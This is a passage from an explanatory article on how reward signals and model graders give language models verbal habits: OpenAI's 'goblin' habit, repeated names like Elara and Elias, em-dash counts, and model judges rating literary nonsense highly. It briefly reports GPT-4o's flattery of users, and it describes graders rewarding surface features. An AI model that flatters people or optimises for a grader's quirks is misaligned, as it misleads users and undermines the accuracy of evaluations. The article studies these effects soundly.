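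The case is good evidence that a reward for style can favor a particular word, and that the word can then spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It isn't evidence about human taste, because OpenAI doesn't say that human raters liked goblins or explain how it built the Nerdy reward. The reward may have come from people's choices, and people do tend to find rare words funny in isolation. It may equally have come from a language model that graded replies against a description of the personality, so the preference for goblins could have come from that model. OpenAI linked GPT-4o's flattery partly to users' ratings, but it doesn't link the goblins to human ratings.

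Raters who enjoyed the goblins may not have wanted so many. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only across model generations.

### Elara, Elias and the lighthouse

Repeated names in machine-written fiction are just as hard to notice in a single story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using simple requests such as "Write a story." At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

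*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured name repetition across 20 models and four languages. Each story had to include five pictured or listed things in a fixed order, so the prompts were less open than Hamilton and Mimno's. Even so, a model's most common name accounted for 20.9% of its named characters on average. In English, 18.0% of named characters were called Elara. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

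The popularity of names among parents does not fully explain the models' choices. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most common in the official register. In French, Leo ranked first in both, but it was the name of 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of newborns.

The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the repetition. The table shows the average share of characters given a model's most frequent name and, for the English stories, the share of names that appear in the US register.

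| Method | Most frequent name | Registered names (English) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favorite names | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Placeholders, with names added afterward | 10.2% | 39.1% |
| Placeholders, with overused names rejected | 2.6% | 43.7% |

Banning names partly shifted the repetition to other names. A version of Google's Gemma that had favored Tiber used Hemlock 44 times after the ban, and Ministral switched from Elias to Veyra. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it called 78 characters Zorvath.

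In the last method, the model proposes five sets of names and a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program then picks the most probable set in which every name accounts for less than 2% of the model's characters so far. This cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which reduced the chance by 89% even when the program rejected nothing. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

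Three readers, one of them the paper's first author, barely noticed the difference when they compared pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each. When a story from the last method was paired with an ordinary one, most of them found its names more natural in 6 of the 8 pairs with a clear verdict, but found the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Both results could be due to chance. A reader who sees the name Elara once has no reason to object to it, so neither pairwise preferences nor a reward model that scores one story at a time will penalize a name for recurring across stories.

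### Where the names came from

Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source in the public training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models they studied. Their 11 words were rare in its pretraining text and appeared in only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories used in later training. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% in the data for direct preference optimization and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. They conclude that a few examples had an outsized influence. They speculate that training steers models toward the safest stories, away from adult content and other people's characters, but they did not test this.

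The rise from 3.0% to 8.0% is not enough to show that raters preferred stories that mention Elias and his lighthouse, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen story in each pair of the preference data. If the rejected stories mention them just as often, the raters' choices would not have trained the model to favor such stories.

The 3.8% figure may also understate what the model learned about simple requests. Many of the training stories are fan fiction or adult stories, which users presumably asked for specifically. The lighthouse stories were concentrated among more generic fiction, which a model may mainly draw on when asked only to "write a story."

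Mozo Quesada and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues, name typicality bias, human raters' preference for the familiar, as a cause. They couldn't test this with their own data, because they compared finished models and had no ratings from the people whose preferences were used to train those models. Names such as Elara are an awkward example of this bias because they are very rare in ordinary text, though a rare name may become much more probable once a story has a certain kind of setting.

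The words suggest a particular taste. Besides lighthouse keepers, the stories are full of clockmakers, bakers and librarians. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them. Readers in the study perceived machine-written stories as kitschier than human ones, after controlling for what each reader meant by the word. This is better evidence that models produce kitsch than that training is the cause.

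Punctuation habits also differ between developers. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in text by models told to avoid them. GPT-4.1 still produced 9.10 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 5.41, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro none. The paper attributes the differences to post-training, but cautions that the companies' methods differ in many ways besides preference training. The counts also depend on how well each model follows instructions. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 produced 0.29, so such habits can fade between generations as well as grow.

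### Nonsense that sounds literary

If developers use language models to judge one another's writing, a verbal habit can come from what the judging model rates highly rather than from what people prefer. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich published a test of such judges in August 2025 and later tested a larger set of models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes the follow-up. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding technical jargon, references to the body and film-noir atmosphere, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

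The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One highly rated example begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

This is a clearer case of rewarding surface features than most, since the added words make the text less meaningful. It is also hard to explain by typicality bias, because the sentences are so improbable. But Heilig tested models, so his results don't establish that human raters would choose the same sentences. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubts that people are so different from models. Juzek and Ward's participants showed at most a slight preference for overused academic words, but the abstracts they read still made sense.

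Heilig warns that models trained on one another's judgments could pass this preference for nonsense from version to version, much as reused outputs may have passed on the goblins. In his later tests, GPT began to describe some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI had noticed his work and adjusted the model. The phrases may also have entered the training data through his publication. In either case, low ratings for those phrases would no longer show that the model had stopped favoring nonsense, so later tests need new phrases.

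### What a case can add to an experiment

Experimenters have to choose which features to measure, and few would have chosen the word "goblin". OpenAI checked it only because one researcher happened to see it a few times. The company could also follow the habit through successive models and millions of real conversations, whereas the experiments with jokes and captions used one small model and one or two rounds of training. Such an experiment would have missed a habit that continued after OpenAI removed the personality that encouraged it.

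OpenAI changed the models, their data and their rewards between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, so comparing those releases can't isolate the cause of the rise in goblins. Training two copies of one model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would show how many goblins the reward added. Training two more, one with the creature examples and one without, would show how many the feedback loop added. To connect either result to human taste, OpenAI would also need people to choose between replies that differ only in whether they mention a goblin.

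Published cases are also an unusual sample. Llama 4's chatty test version and GPT-4o's flattery drew public complaints, and mentions of goblins are easy to spot and fun to write about. A model that used "quiet" or "gentle" slightly too often might never prompt an investigation, so we can't tell from these cases how often a reward for style produces a verbal habit.
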